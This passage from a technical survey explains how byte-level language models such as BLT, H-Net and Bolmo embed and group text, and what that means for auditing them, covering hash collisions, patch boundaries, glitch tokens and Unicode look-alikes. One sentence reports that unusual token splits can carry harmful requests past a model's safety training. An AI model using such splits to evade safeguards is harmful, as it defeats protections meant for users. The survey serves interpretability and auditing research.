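| 5 | 1.1 trillion | 2.2 million | 14.3 million | 29 |
| 8 | 1.8 × 10¹⁹ | 3.7 × 10¹³ | 282 billion | 565,000 |

The counts for all byte strings overstate the problem because most of those strings never occur in any text. Even the lowercase counts include a lot of gibberish. Still, many longer strings are certain to share rows.

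A small calculation shows how unrelated words end up together. The hash multiplies each byte by a power of a large prime $a$, adds the results, and keeps the remainder after division by the table size:

$$\mathrm{Hash}(g_{i,n}) = \Big(\sum_{j=1}^{n} b_{i-j+1}\, a^{\,j-1}\Big) \bmod 500{,}000$$

Pagnoni and colleagues specify only that $a$ has ten digits. Suppose it is 1,000,000,007, which leaves a remainder of 7 when divided by 500,000. For a string of three bytes, the row number is then the last byte, plus 7 times the middle one, plus 49 times the first. The bytes of "shy" are 115, 104 and 121, and those of "sir" are 115, 105 and 114:

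$$\text{shy: } 121 + 7 \times 104 + 49 \times 115 = 6484$$
$$\text{sir: } 114 + 7 \times 105 + 49 \times 115 = 6484$$

"Shy" and "sir" both use row 6484. During training, every occurrence of either word adjusts the same vector, which ends up as a compromise between the two words' uses. This prime makes hand calculation easy but is unusually bad at spreading strings out, since it maps all three-byte strings to fewer than 15,000 rows. A better prime would separate "shy" from "sir", but other strings would still share rows because there are 16.8 million three-byte strings and only 500,000 rows.

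Under this formula, two strings that collide still collide after the same bytes are put in front of both, because those bytes add the same amount to each sum. The last letters of "a shy" and "a sir" therefore get the same row from each of the three-byte, four-byte and five-byte tables. Longer strings help distinguish the two words only where the preceding text differs. When it is the same, the sum $e_i$ distinguishes them only by the byte vectors for *y* and *r*, and the encoder's layers have to recover the rest from the neighbouring letters.

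Someone with access to the training text could still run the hash over it and list the strings that fall into each row, with their frequencies. If "cats" accounted for nearly all the uses of its row, it would be fair to call it the row for "cats". However, this label would be statistical and would depend on having the training data.

The tables also matter because they hold nearly all of the local encoder's parameters and improve the model's predictions. In the 8-billion-parameter model, each row holds 1,280 numbers, so six tables of 500,000 rows contain 3.84 billion parameters, while the rest of the local encoder has 20 million. Hwang and colleagues give the tables' total as 3 billion. Pagnoni and colleagues found that adding tables with 400,000 rows per string length to a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 100 billion bytes lowered the loss on a sample of the training data from 0.850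 to 0.826 bits per byte. Tables for shorter strings helped more than those for longer ones.

Giving frequent strings their own rows could bring the same benefit. In an earlier version, the 100,000 most frequent strings of each length had their own rows, and only rarer strings were hashed. Pagnoni and colleagues moved away from frequency tables because these don't represent rare strings at all. A mixed design, with 200,000 rows per length for frequent strings and 200,000 for hashes, also reached 0.826. On Wikipedia it was barely worse than hashes alone, at 0.833 against 0.831. At that scale, half of the rows could have been as readable as a vocabulary with almost no loss in prediction. This suggests that the unreadable table is more convenient than necessary, though the comparison doesn't extend to 8 billion parameters.

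### From bytes to patches and back

After the lookup, BLT's encoder has to turn a variable number of byte vectors into one patch vector. In the 8-billion model it has a single transformer layer, in which each byte can draw on a window of earlier bytes. A cross-attention step follows, which is attention from one set of vectors to another. Each patch starts with a query made by taking the largest value in each dimension across its byte vectors. The query then collects information from those bytes:

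$$P_l = P_{l-1} + W_o\,\mathrm{softmax}\!\left(\frac{QK^{\top}}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here $Q$ comes from the patches, $K$ and $V$ come from the bytes, and $W_o$ is a learned matrix. A mask lets each patch attend only to its own bytes.

The attention weights are easy to inspect, and they show how strongly the patch "eorge R.R. Martin" draws on each of its letters. But the patch vector can also depend on bytes outside the patch, because each byte vector already contains information from earlier bytes. That information comes through the encoder's window and through hash strings of up to eight bytes, and both can cross patch boundaries. The vector for "eorge R.R. Martin" can therefore include information about the missing *G*. This helps the model, but it means an auditor can't fully describe a patch vector by listing the bytes in the patch.

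The global model is an ordinary transformer with 32 layers and 6.4 billion parameters. It treats patches much as a subword model treats tokens, so saving and swapping activations works the same way. The local decoder, with six layers and 120 million parameters, converts the global model's output back into bytes.

Timing complicates these interventions. *Fast Byte Latent Transformer* (Kallini, Pagnoni and colleagues, 2026) describes an arrangement in which each byte attends to the global model's output for the previous patch, except the last byte of a patch, which attends to the output for its own. So from the *e* of "eorge" to the *i* of "Martin", the latest output available from the global model is the one it computed after "G". *Scratchpad Patching* calls this gap "patch lag". A swapped patch vector can't affect any prediction before the last byte of that patch, so an experimenter who measures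 earlier will find no effect even if the binding is there.

Information can also bypass the global model. According to Pagnoni and colleagues, the decoder starts from the encoder's final byte vectors. Kallini and colleagues say it starts from a fresh lookup of byte embeddings, so the code of the particular version is worth checking. In both accounts the decoder receives the bytes directly, which is one way for spelling to survive pooling. This also means that if swapping a patch vector doesn't change the output, the model may still have used the information by the direct route.

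### Boundaries learned with the rest of the model

H-Net, which Hwang and colleagues tested at sizes comparable to a subword transformer of up to 1.3 billion parameters, has no separate boundary model. Its local encoder consists of four layers of the state space type. After they have produced a vector $\hat{x}_t$ for each byte, a routing step compares neighbours:

$$p_t = \frac{1 - \cos\big(W_q\hat{x}_t,\; W_k\hat{x}_{t-1}\big)}{2}$$

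The learned matrix $W_q$ projects the current byte's vector, and $W_k$ projects the previous byte's. The cosine measures how similar the two projections are, from 1 when they point the same way to −1 when they point in opposite directions, so $p_t$ runs from 0 to 1. The model places a boundary wherever $p_t$ is at least 0.5, which happens when the similarity is zero or negative. For example, a similarity of 0.2 gives $p_t = 0.4$ and no boundary, while −0.6 gives $p_t = 0.8$ and a boundary. The first byte always gets a boundary.

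These scores are among the most convenient objects to inspect in any of these models, because there is one for each byte, it has a fixed range, and it distinguishes a clear boundary from a marginal one. In the single-stage model, most boundaries fall at spaces. But $W_q$ and $W_k$ are learned, so a high score shows only that the two projections differ, not what about the text made them differ.

H-Net then keeps the vectors at boundary positions and discards the others. It has no pooling step to inspect, so the encoder must already have put the relevant information into the vectors it keeps. Hwang and colleagues also tried averaging, taking the maximum and cross-attention, and found that simple selection did about as well.

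An auditor can easily attach these vectors to the wrong text. The encoder reads from left to right, so the vector at a boundary can only describe the bytes up to that point. In an illustration with the phrase "new product!", Hwang and colleagues label the vector kept at the exclamation mark as representing the letters that lead up to it. An auditor who assigned it to the text that follows would be one patch off. The illustration shows how the model is supposed to work rather than measured behavior, and the design does not limit the vector to the latest patch.

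A yes-or-no boundary is awkward for training, which works by making small adjustments. H-Net therefore blends the outputs of its global model before returning them to the bytes. If $\hat{z}_t$ is the output for patch $t$ and $P_t$ is the score of its boundary,

$$\bar{z}_t = P_t\,\hat{z}_t + (1 - P_t)\,\bar{z}_{t-1}$$

With three patches whose scores are 1.0, 0.6 and 0.9, the third result is

$$\bar{z}_3 = 0.9\,\hat{z}_3 + 0.06\,\hat{z}_2 + 0.04\,\hat{z}_1$$

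This step keeps a patch nearly separate when its boundary score is high, and mixes in more of the earlier patches as the score falls. When Hwang and colleagues removed the step, the average patch length fluctuated severely during training and the model performed worse. Because of the mixing, an intervention on one patch also affects the bytes of later patches, but an experimenter can calculate by how much from the scores. The mixing happens after the global model, so it doesn't blur the patch vectors that the global model receives.

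Something also has to stop the model from making every byte a patch, which would be expensive, or from making hardly any. H-Net does this with an extra training loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{ratio}} = \frac{N}{N-1}\Big((N-1)\,F\,G + (1-F)(1-G)\Big)$$

$F$ is the share of bytes that start a patch, $G$ is the average of the scores $p_t$, and $N$ is the intended number of bytes per patch. If $F$ and $G$ both equal $1/N$, the loss is 1. With $N = 6$ and both $F$ and $G$ equal to $1/2$, it is 1.8. Training can adjust $G$ directly but not $F$, because $F$ is based on a count. The loss changes with $G$ at a rate proportional to $NF - 1$, so minimizing it lowers the scores when there are too many boundaries and raises them when there are too few.

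The ratio loss influences the number of boundaries but doesn't fix it exactly, because its weight in the total loss is only 0.03. With a target of six bytes per patch, the smaller single-stage model's patches averaged 4.8 bytes. The ratio loss has no term for where the boundaries go or what they mean. The model learns their positions from the ordinary next-byte prediction loss.

H-Net's global model can be another H-Net. This two-stage version has two sets of scores and two sets of patch vectors. Its inner patches average about seven bytes on English text. An auditor looking for a word would have to search both levels.

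There are other ways to learn boundaries. Deng, Lokegaonkar and colleagues (2026), in *ByteFlow*, a conference paper at ICLR, score each byte by how much it adds to the variety of the vectors so far. The measure is

$$R(h_{1:t}) = \frac{1}{2}\log\det\!\left(I + \frac{d}{\varepsilon^2}\,h_{1:t}h_{1:t}^{\top}\right)$$

where $h_{1:t}$ contains the encoder's vectors up to byte $t$, $d$ is their length and $\varepsilon$ sets the sensitivity. It grows when a new vector points in a direction that earlier ones didn't cover. The model keeps a fixed number of positions with the largest increases. The score has a clear mathematical definition, but a byte's rank depends on every competing position in the passage, so its own score is not enough to explain why it became a boundary.

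### Keeping the old vocabulary

Bolmo takes the opposite approach to the index problem. Minixhofer and colleagues started from trained subword models, Olmo 3 with 7 billion parameters and OLMo 2 with 1 billion, and converted them to read bytes. At each byte, Bolmo adds two rows:

$$e_i = T_{\text{byte}}(x_i) + T_{\text{subword}}(x_{:i})$$

The subword row is the one for the longest item in the original vocabulary that ends at the current byte. As the model reads "cats", it might add the rows for "c", "ca", "cat" and "cats" in turn, depending on the vocabulary.

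This does the same job as BLT's hash tables, which Minixhofer and colleagues cite as their inspiration. But here each row belongs to exactly one string, so an auditor can look up its label. Unlike a normal tokenizer, the lookup ignores where tokens would begin and end. For example, the second *t* in "together" might bring in the row for "get", which the tokenizer would never have used there.

Bolmo also imitates the tokenizer's boundaries. Its boundary score has the same form as H-Net's but compares the current byte with the next one. It needs this byte of lookahead because a subword tokenizer also uses later text to place boundaries. To cut "flowerbed" after "flower", a model has to know that a *b* follows. Without lookahead, it must either cut after "flower" every time, even in "flowers", or wait and produce "flowerb". With lookahead, Bolmo matches the tokenizer's decisions more than 99%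 of the time. Bolmo cannot look ahead while generating text, so its decoder predicts the boundary along with each byte, which doubles the number of output symbols from 256 to 512. Bolmo therefore has two boundary predictors, one for the prompt and one for its own output.

The vector at the last byte of each patch becomes the patch vector. In the first stage of the conversion, Minixhofer and colleagues froze the original global model and trained the new encoder to supply what it was used to. They did not require the patch vector for "cats" to equal the old row for "cats". They ran both through the first four layers of the global model and trained the encoder to make the results match:

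$$\mathcal{L}_{E} = \big\lVert M_{:4}(\text{patch vectors}) - M_{:4}(\text{subword rows}) \big\rVert$$

This worked substantially better than matching the vectors directly, as Hwang and colleagues had done when they converted a Llama model. The difference matters for an audit because training made a patch vector in Bolmo act like the old row, but not necessarily resemble it. A nearest-row search like the one Kaplan and colleagues used could therefore fail at the global model's input and succeed four layers later.

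After this stage, every patch has a labelled counterpart in the original model, and an experimenter could test a binding by swapping one for the other. It is uncertain how well this correspondence holds in the finished model, because the second stage trains all the weights on 39.3 billion tokens' worth of text without the matching loss, and nothing else explicitly keeps the two aligned.

The readable table isn't essential to Bolmo either. Minixhofer and colleagues say that a larger local encoder generally performs as well without it, and that they kept it for efficiency. Because the global model learned its representations from subword tokens, finding a clean binding in Bolmo would show that bindings can survive a switch to bytes. It would be much weaker evidence about bindings in a model trained only on bytes.

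### What an auditor can examine in each design

The table omits the activations at each byte, which every design in it has. Objects that are easy to list aren't necessarily informative. MegaByte's boundaries, for example, are the most predictable and reveal the least about the text.

| Model | Embedding rows | Rows for longer strings | Boundaries | Patch vectors |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ByT5 | One per byte value, plus three markers | None | None | None |
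| MambaByte | One per byte value | None | None | None |
| MegaByte | One per byte value | None | Every *k* bytes, known in advance | Byte representations joined end to end |
| SpaceByte | One per byte value | None | Set by a written rule that anyone can check | One per patch, from a local encoder |
| Byte Latent Transformer | One per byte value | About three million hash rows, each open to many strings | Set by a separate 100-million-parameter model and an adjustable threshold | Pooled from the patch's bytes, with visible attention weights |
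| H-Net | One per byte value | None | A learned score between 0 and 1 at each byte | The encoder's vector at the boundary byte, describing the text before it |
| Bolmo | One per byte value | The original subword rows, one string each | A learned score trained to copy a tokenizer | The encoder's vector at the patch's last byte, with a subword row to compare it to |

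## Does the same text always enter the model in the same form?

The same text always has the same raw bytes, because UTF-8 allows exactly one byte sequence for a given string of characters. For example, "cats" is always 63 61 74 73 in hexadecimal. A token vocabulary usually allows several token sequences for the same string. However, most recent byte-level models then group the bytes into patches, and the same bytes can be grouped in different ways.

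### Many token sequences, one byte sequence

A word of $n$ letters has $n-1$ gaps, and each gap either has a cut or doesn't, so there are $2^{n-1}$ ways to split it. For "cats" there are eight:

cats, c·ats, ca·ts, cat·s, c·a·ts, c·at·s, ca·t·s, c·a·t·s

A vocabulary permits only the splits whose pieces it lists. Ghosh and Jyothi (2026), in *Language Models are not Equally Robust to Non-Canonical Tokenization across Languages*, write the permitted set for a string $x$ as

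$$\mathcal{T}(x) = \{\, t \in V^* : \mathrm{decode}(t) = x \,\}$$

where $V^*$ contains every sequence of vocabulary items and "decode" joins the items back into text. Geh, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Where is the signal in tokenization space?*, counted 52 members of this set for "Tokens" under Llama 2's vocabulary. Six letters alone allow only 32 splits, so the count presumably includes a space symbol in front of the word. The abstract of their own paper has more than $10^{267}$.

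A tokenizer always chooses the same one of these for a given text, called the canonical tokenization. BPE tokens also don't cross the spaces between words. Zheng, Liu and colleagues (2025) point out in *Broken Tokens?* that a word with spaces around it therefore gets the same tokens in every sentence. So a tokenizer does well on the second test for ordinary English prompts, despite the huge number of alternatives.

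Text that the model writes is less predictable, because the model can produce any sequence of tokens. Geh and colleagues found that freely generated text departed from the canonical form, the tokenizer's own split, more often as it grew longer, mostly in code and in languages other than English. It can also happen with English words. Gemma's tokenizer splits "tongueless" into "tong", "uel" and "ess", but the model gives that split a probability of 0.474 and the more sensible "tongue" plus "less" 0.518. An audit that covers only the canonical split may miss the one the model uses when it writes the word.

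Splitting the same text differently can change what a model does. Zheng and colleagues gave three instruction-tuned models randomly split text on 20 benchmarks. Qwen-2.5-7B kept 93.4% of its normal performance, Llama-3.1-8B kept 87.7% and OLMo-2-7B kept 73.1%. Ghosh and Jyothi ran a similar test in 27 languages. Llama-3.1-8B had the largest average loss, at 23.7%, compared with 11.4% for Qwen3-8B and 9.9% for Gemma-3-12B. Losses were larger in languages whose words the tokenizer already breaks into many pieces. Unusual splits can also get harmful requests past a model's safety training, at least in English.

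Models that had not yet been instruction-tuned did much worse. Given a prompt split into single characters, they replied with strings such as "Yoou" and "haviin". Zheng and colleagues conclude that these models understand the prompt but treat it as misspelled and imitate the misspelling. So a model can interpret the same correctly spelled text differently depending on how it is split.

### Later letters can change earlier cuts

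BPE starts with single bytes and joins neighbouring pieces in an order of priority fixed in advance, rather than from left to right, so a letter near the end of a word can affect how the letters before it are grouped. Llama-3.2-1B's tokenizer, for example, splits "processin" into "process" and "in" but keeps "processing" as a single token.

In *Are you going to finish that?*, Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave the model a prompt ending in "natural language processin" and found that the probability of "g" as the next token was only 0.002. During training, "processing" had always appeared as one token, so the split into "process" and "in" was evidence that no "g" would follow, even though the letters themselves allow one.

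Few people stop typing in the middle of an English word, but in other kinds of text a prompt can end at a natural boundary and still end inside a token. German *Eigelb* (egg yolk) joins *Ei* (egg) and *gelb* (yellow), but the tokenizer splits it into "E", "igel" and "b", so the boundary between the two words falls inside "igel". Across seven tokenizers, Xu and colleagues found that 14% to 25% of word boundaries in Chinese text fell inside a token. In code, more than half of the boundaries after punctuation fell inside a token for every tokenizer except Gemma's. When they asked models to repeat a sentence and ended the prompt partway through the repetition at such a boundary, accuracy fell by 60% to 95%.

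Some methods correct the predictions. *Exact Byte-Level Probabilities from Tokenized Language Models for FIM-Tasks and Model Ensembles* (Phan, Amos and colleagues, 2025) shows how to convert a token model's probabilities into exact probabilities for the next byte, without further training. *Sampling from Your Language Model One Byte at a Time* (2025) describes another method, which raised accuracy on the repetition task to 100% when Xu and colleagues tried it. These methods correct only the model's output. The model still processes the word as tokens, and any binding still starts from them.

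BLT can't let later text change earlier cuts. While generating, it has to decide at each byte whether to run its large global model, and the later bytes don't exist yet. Pagnoni and colleagues call the resulting requirement incremental patching:

$$f_p(x_{<i}) = f_p(x)_{<i}$$

The function $f_p$ marks each byte with 1 if it starts a patch and 0 if it doesn't, and $x_{<i}$ means the bytes before position $i$. The left side applies the function to those bytes alone, while the right side applies it to the whole text and keeps only the marks for those bytes. The two sides must agree for every $i$.

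BPE fails this condition on "processing". Leaving aside the space in front, the marks for the first nine letters are

$$f(\text{processin}) = 1\,0\,0\,0\,0\,0\,0\,1\,0$$
$$f(\text{processing})_{<10} = 1\,0\,0\,0\,0\,0\,0\,0\,0$$

and they differ at the eighth letter. BLT's entropy rule meets the condition because the entropy at each position depends only on the bytes before it. This is convenient for experiments. Someone can write several prompts with the same opening and different endings, and BLT will cut the opening identically in all of them.

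### Earlier text can change later cuts

The drawback is that BLT's patch boundaries depend on the preceding text, so the same word may be split differently in different sentences. In an example from Pagnoni and colleagues, the entropy rule split "George R.R. Martin" into "G" and "eorge R.R. Martin" in a sentence that had already mentioned *Game of Thrones*. In a sentence about English kings, the small entropy model's next-byte entropy would probably be higher after "George", which could start a new patch there.

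The model can divide the same text differently even within one prompt. Pagnoni and colleagues show a multiple-choice question in which the phrase "10 times, with an rms deviation of about" occurs four times. The model divides the first occurrence into many patches, but it groups the next three into very large patches because a repeated phrase is easy to predict. They suggest that this may hurt reasoning, since the global model runs less often on the repeated text.

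For their largest entropy-based model, they reset the entropy model at every new line and used the rule that cuts where entropy jumps. A line should then be cut the same way wherever it appears, except perhaps at its first byte, where the rule compares entropy across the line break. Within a line, the cuts still depend on the preceding words.

Two preprints show that where the text is cut can affect the answer. *Easy to anticipate, hard to compute* (2026) tested a 1-billion-parameter BLT on worked solutions to arithmetic problems. After "16 - 3 - 4 =", the next byte is almost certainly a digit. Even if all ten digits were equally likely, the entropy would be only $\log_2 10 = 3.32$ bits, so a strict threshold often puts no boundary there, although the model must calculate the result.

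*When the next byte's type is fixed* (2026) compared two ways of grouping the same bytes into patches, using the same model weights. When only 10% of bytes could start a patch, the entropy rule started one at 16% of the computed results, and the model got 19.0% of those results exactly right. Moving boundaries to follow each equals sign, without changing the total number of patches, raised accuracy by 19 to 33 percentage points, so the difference came from the grouping. Small changes in wording also moved the boundaries. Writing "is" instead of "=" before each value raised the share of values that started a patch from 18.9% to 65.7%.

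Patches in these experiments averaged about ten bytes, compared with about 4.5 in the 8-billion-parameter BLT model, so grouping may affect answers less at BLT's usual patch lengths. But the results show that an audit can't ignore how the bytes are grouped.

Patching at spaces, as SpaceByte does, avoids most of this variation. "George" gets the same boundaries in every sentence, apart from the space or punctuation mark that closes the patch. Performance seems to drop moderately. Pagnoni and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter models with both rules, and the space-based one averaged 58.0 on seven tasks, against 61.1 for the entropy-based one. Part of that gap may come from patch length, because the space-based model's patches were about a third longer, so it ran its global model less often. The patch vector can still vary when the boundaries are stable, since the local encoder can bring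 in information from earlier words.

H-Net's learned boundaries also depend on context. Hwang and colleagues consider this an advantage, and show H-Net placing boundaries based on content in a passage after they removed its spaces.

| Design | Can later text change an earlier cut? | Can earlier text change the cuts in a word? |
|---|---|---|
| BPE tokenizer | Yes, within a word | No, where spaces separate words |
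| MegaByte | No | Yes, by shifting the word's position |
| SpaceByte | No | No, where spaces separate words |
| Byte Latent Transformer | No | Yes |
| H-Net | No | Yes |
| Bolmo, reading a prompt | Yes, with one byte of lookahead | Possibly, though it was trained to copy a tokenizer |

Flat byte models aren't in the table because they make no cuts in the text. They are the only models that pass the second test without qualification. Among the others, a BPE tokenizer is more consistent than BLT for English words in running text.

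### Vocabulary entries that training barely touched

A token can have a row in the embedding table but almost no learned meaning. Developers often build the tokenizer from one collection of text and train the model on another. If a string is common in the first collection but missing from the second, its row hardly changes during training. Tokens like this are known as glitch tokens because they can trigger invented or garbled output. A well-known example is "SolidGoldMagikarp", with a space in front.

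*Fishing for Magikarp* (Land and Bartolo, 2024) presents a way to find under-trained tokens using the embedding table. If a model has separate input and output tables, only weight decay, a routine shrinking of the weights, affects the input row of a token that never occurs in training. The row therefore shrinks towards zero or stays at its small starting value, so it comes first when the rows are sorted from shortest to longest.

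Where one table serves both purposes, they average the rows of entries known to be unused. If $u$ is that average and $E_i$ is the row for token $i$, the score is

$$C_i = 1 - \frac{E_i \cdot u}{\lVert E_i\rVert\,\lVert u\rVert}$$

A score near zero means a token's output row points in almost the same direction as the rows of unused tokens. This works because training pushes the output rows of all tokens that are never the correct next token in a similar direction.

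Land and Bartolo then tested the most suspicious 2% of tokens with repetitive prompts that make a model very likely to produce a normal token. They counted a token as confirmed if its probability stayed below 1%. To check that the 2% shortlist was long enough, they ran the same test on 49,575 tokens of the 7-billion-parameter model OLMo v1.7. This confirmed 191 tokens, and 175 of them were on the shortlist.

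Reading the vocabulary isn't enough to find these tokens. GPT-2 and GPT-J use the same tokenizer, but Land and Bartolo confirmed 49 faulty tokens in GPT-2 Medium and 200 in GPT-J. GPT-J's training data was less similar to the text used to build the tokenizer. "SolidGoldMagikarp" was among the confirmed tokens in GPT-J but not in GPT-2.

Untrained rows are easy to find in a table of byte values. Valid UTF-8 uses only 243 of the 256 values, so ordinary text never trains the other 13 rows. A flat byte model can still receive sequences of bytes that it has rarely or never seen together. The rows for those bytes are well trained, so the difficulty lies in the layers, as it does when a subword model receives an unfamiliar sequence of common tokens.

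BLT's hash rows are harder to audit. An auditor could sort all three million rows by length, as Land and Bartolo did, but a suspicious row would be identified by a number instead of a string, so the auditor would still have to work out which strings map to it.

Shared rows could also hide a different fault. Suppose a rare string maps to a row that was trained on a common, unrelated string. The row works for the common string, but when the rare string appears, the row gives the model information about something else. Inspecting the rows alone would not reveal this, because the row has a normal length and the fault is in how the rare string is matched to it.

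Rare byte strings or hash rows may have milder effects than glitch tokens, because BLT averages each hash row with five others and with the byte's own vector, whereas a subword model uses a single row for each token. But no published study seems to have tested whether they cause glitch-like behaviour, so it isn't known whether the fault exists or how common it is.

Bolmo might repair some faulty rows. BPE keeps the intermediate pieces it used to build longer tokens, and many of these pieces almost never occur by themselves. GPT-2's vocabulary, for example, contains "TheNitrome", which was used to build "TheNitromeFan". Bolmo looks up the longest vocabulary item that ends at each byte, so it would use the row for such a piece every time it read the longer string. This could train rows that the tokenizer almost never used, provided the longer string occurs in the new data.

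### Text that only looks the same

UTF-8 gives the same characters the same bytes, but people compare text by how it looks. The rows below show how far bytes and appearance can differ.

| What a reader sees | What it contains | UTF-8 bytes |
|---|---|---|
| cats | four Latin letters | 63 61 74 73 |
| cats | a Cyrillic letter in place of the Latin *a* | 63 D0 B0 74 73 |
| cats | an invisible zero-width space after the *a* | 63 61 E2 80 8B 74 73 |
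| Å | one composed character | C3 85 |
| Å | the letter *A* followed by a combining ring | 41 CC 8A |

Unicode, the standard that assigns a number to every character, defines normalisation procedures that remove some of these differences. One form, NFC, turns the two-part Å into the single character. Another, NFKC, also replaces stylistic variants, turning a Gothic 𝔗 into a plain T.

Neither normalisation form turns a Cyrillic letter into a Latin one, even when the two look the same. *Stringalign* (2026), which describes a tool for evaluating transcriptions, notes that such look-alikes cannot be normalised to the same character. According to *No Tokenizer, Still a Gap* (2026), people usually assume that NFKC handles look-alikes. Skeleton mapping, a separate procedure, converts look-alikes from different scripts to a shared form, but it doesn't remove invisible characters.

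There are many invisible characters to look for. *Data Provenance Auditing of Fine-Tuned Large Language Models with a Text-Preserving Technique* (2025) tested 235 control and formatting characters in a terminal, a text document and a spreadsheet file, and found 130 that had no visible effect. Deleting them all isn't safe, because some belong to normal spelling. Persian uses the zero-width non-joiner inside words, and writers often leave it out or put it in the wrong place. *H-Net++* (2025), a paper on a version of H-Net for Persian, credits the model's ability to move its boundaries for its robustness to such errors. Moving boundaries may help performance, but it also means the same word can reach the global model in different groupings.

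Even a byte model may not receive exactly the bytes the user typed. Kim (2026) reports in *The Right Byte First* that Bolmo's released software runs the original tokenizer, which applies NFC, and then joins the bytes of the resulting tokens. With NFC, both versions of Å enter as C3 85, but the Cyrillic letter still has different bytes. An audit therefore has to include the software that processes text before it reaches the model.

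When a difference does reach the model, its effect depends on the model's design. A look-alike letter can disrupt a subword model's tokens as badly as a typo. *Post-OCR Correction of Mixed-Script Uzbek Text* (2026) notes this weakness and uses ByT5 to correct scanned text that mixes such letters. In ByT5, a look-alike letter changes only the bytes for that letter.

Replacing a single byte has wider effects in BLT. It changes the string behind all six hash lookups at that position and at each of the next two, then behind five, four, three, two and one lookups at the five positions after that. In total, 33 lookups change, and the resulting changes in entropy may also move patch boundaries.

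Kim measured how often patch boundaries move in models of Bolmo's type by replacing one vowel mark or base letter with another that takes the same number of bytes. The test covered 17 languages, most of them South or Southeast Asian. For Bwen-8B, a conversion of Qwen3-8B, at least one of the two replacements changed the number of patches in 52.5% of 3,400 items. For Bolmo's 1-billion and 7-billion versions, the figures on a smaller set were 38.6% and 38.4%. The true rates may be higher, because boundaries can move without changing the number of patches. These models learned their boundaries from subword tokenizers, and the experiment doesn't separate the instability they inherited from any that the conversion added.

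## Do learned patches correspond to words, morphemes or concepts?

Learned boundaries that shift with context would be less of a problem for an auditor if they always fell at the edges of words or morphemes (the smallest parts of a word with their own meaning, such as "un" or "ness"). A list of boundaries would then show roughly where the model turns text into meaning. Hwang and colleagues encourage this reading when they write that H-Net discovers "semantically coherent units" without explicit supervision.

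Most of the support for the idea that learned patches correspond to words, morphemes or concepts comes from pictures of a few sentences. Studies that measure boundaries support it much less, and fit better with a simpler account in which a boundary shows where the model uses computation.

### What the pictures show

Hwang and colleagues show where H-Net puts boundaries in one passage of English. The one-stage model puts most of them at spaces, which nearly reproduces SpaceByte's explicit rule. In the two-stage model, the outer level puts boundaries at spaces and around the first few letters of each word, and the inner level joins the resulting pieces into larger units. Many of these units are single words, but others are "such as", "the backbone" and the list marker "(ii)". H-Net still often cut between words when the spaces were deleted from the passage, so it doesn't depend on the space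 byte alone.

*SOMBRERO* (Neitemeier, Serra and colleagues, 2026), a preprint on measuring boundaries, describes this kind of evidence as mainly qualitative. Hwang and colleagues chose the passage, and one passage can show that a model can cut in sensible places but not how often it does. Hwang and colleagues also explain the two-stage pattern more in terms of prediction than meaning. Once a model has read the first letters of a word, the remaining letters are easy to predict, so the larger network adds little.

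In the one-stage H-Net models, learned boundaries and a rule based on spaces gave almost the same prediction results. If the learned boundaries captured units of meaning that the rule misses, one might expect them to do better. At the smaller of two sizes, both versions reached 0.755 bits per byte. At the larger size, H-Net reached 0.728 with learned boundaries and 0.726 with the rule. Hwang and colleagues matched these models for compute but not for patch length, so the comparison is only approximate. The two-stage model did better, at 0.743 and 0.715, but it also has an extra level of processing, so its advantage may not come from more meaningful units.

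H-Net's patches do not always match words. *Adaptive Targeted Dynamic Chunking for Tokenization-Free Hierarchical Model* (Dang, Nakagawa and colleagues, 2026) compares two ways of training H-Nets of up to 1.3 billion parameters. The conventional version had a fixed target of six bytes per patch, while the adaptive version's target started at five bytes and rose towards 6.5 in the last 40% of training. In the paper's example sentence, the conventional model splits "checking" into "ch" and "ecking", puts "the" in the same patch as "ecking", and breaks "model" into three pieces. The adaptive model keeps "checking" and "model" whole.

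Dang and colleagues conclude that adaptive training captures linguistic structure better, but one sentence is weak evidence for that. The two models also perform almost equally well. The conventional one reached 0.766 bits per byte and 51.1% average accuracy on seven tests, compared with 0.760 and 51.7% for the adaptive one. If that sentence is typical, a model can split common words in odd places and lose very little performance. One reason may be that H-Net's encoder reads from left to right, so the vector for a patch that contains "ecking" can still include information about the "ch" before it.

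*ReconSpan* (2026), which groups tokens instead of bytes, interprets its own illustration more cautiously. It starts a new group where a decoder can no longer reconstruct the preceding tokens from one vector. In a 63-token passage, one cut splits the name "Mongol Empire" between its two words. The accompanying text notes that some splits fall inside words and that the example doesn't establish any alignment with syntax or other linguistic structure.

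### Scripts without spaces

English is an easy case because spaces already mark most word boundaries. Chinese has no spaces between words, and each character usually takes three bytes, so a model could cut between words, between the characters of one word, or inside a character.

The two-stage H-Net that Hwang and colleagues trained on Chinese averaged 5.81 bytes per patch, or just under two characters. Many Chinese words have two characters, so the patches may correspond to words, but the average doesn't establish this because it would be the same if the model placed every boundary one byte too late.

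The space rule appears to put nearly every boundary inside a character when applied to Chinese. The H-Net that used it still scored 62.9% on XWinograd, a test of working out what a pronoun refers to, while a transformer with a standard tokenizer scored 59.9% and the two-stage H-Net scored 66.3%. The gap between the space-rule H-Net and the transformer may be noise, and the transformer was slightly better at predicting text. Even so, the space-rule H-Net did about as well as a model whose vocabulary contains whole characters and words, though no reader of Chinese would recognise its patches.

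Many South and Southeast Asian scripts raise a further difficulty, because what a reader sees as one written character may consist of several Unicode characters. Unicode calls such a unit a grapheme cluster. In Devanagari, the script used for Hindi, the cluster कि ("ki") consists of the letter क followed by a vowel sign. The letters कम ("k" and "m") are two separate clusters:

| Text | UTF-8 bytes | Should a boundary follow क? |
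|---|---|---|
| कि | E0 A4 95 E0 A4 BF | No, because the vowel sign belongs to the same cluster |
| कम | E0 A4 95 E0 A4 AE | Yes, if every cluster is to be a separate unit |

The two strings differ only in their sixth byte. A boundary predictor like Bolmo's, which uses one byte of lookahead, has to decide after the third byte, when the next byte is E0 in both strings. As Kim points out, it must therefore make the same decision for both, so training can't make it right about both.

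Kim measured the effect in ordinary text by training small networks to mark every cluster boundary in 17 languages. With UTF-8 and one byte of lookahead, the average of the missed-boundary and false-cut rates was 8.76%. It fell to 0.06% with an encoding that writes these characters in two bytes and puts the more distinctive byte first. Reversing the two bytes raised it to 8.62%, so the improvement came from the byte order, not the shorter encoding. The text and the correct boundaries were the same every time, so whether a predictor finds the edge of a written character can depend on an encoding convention unrelated to the language.

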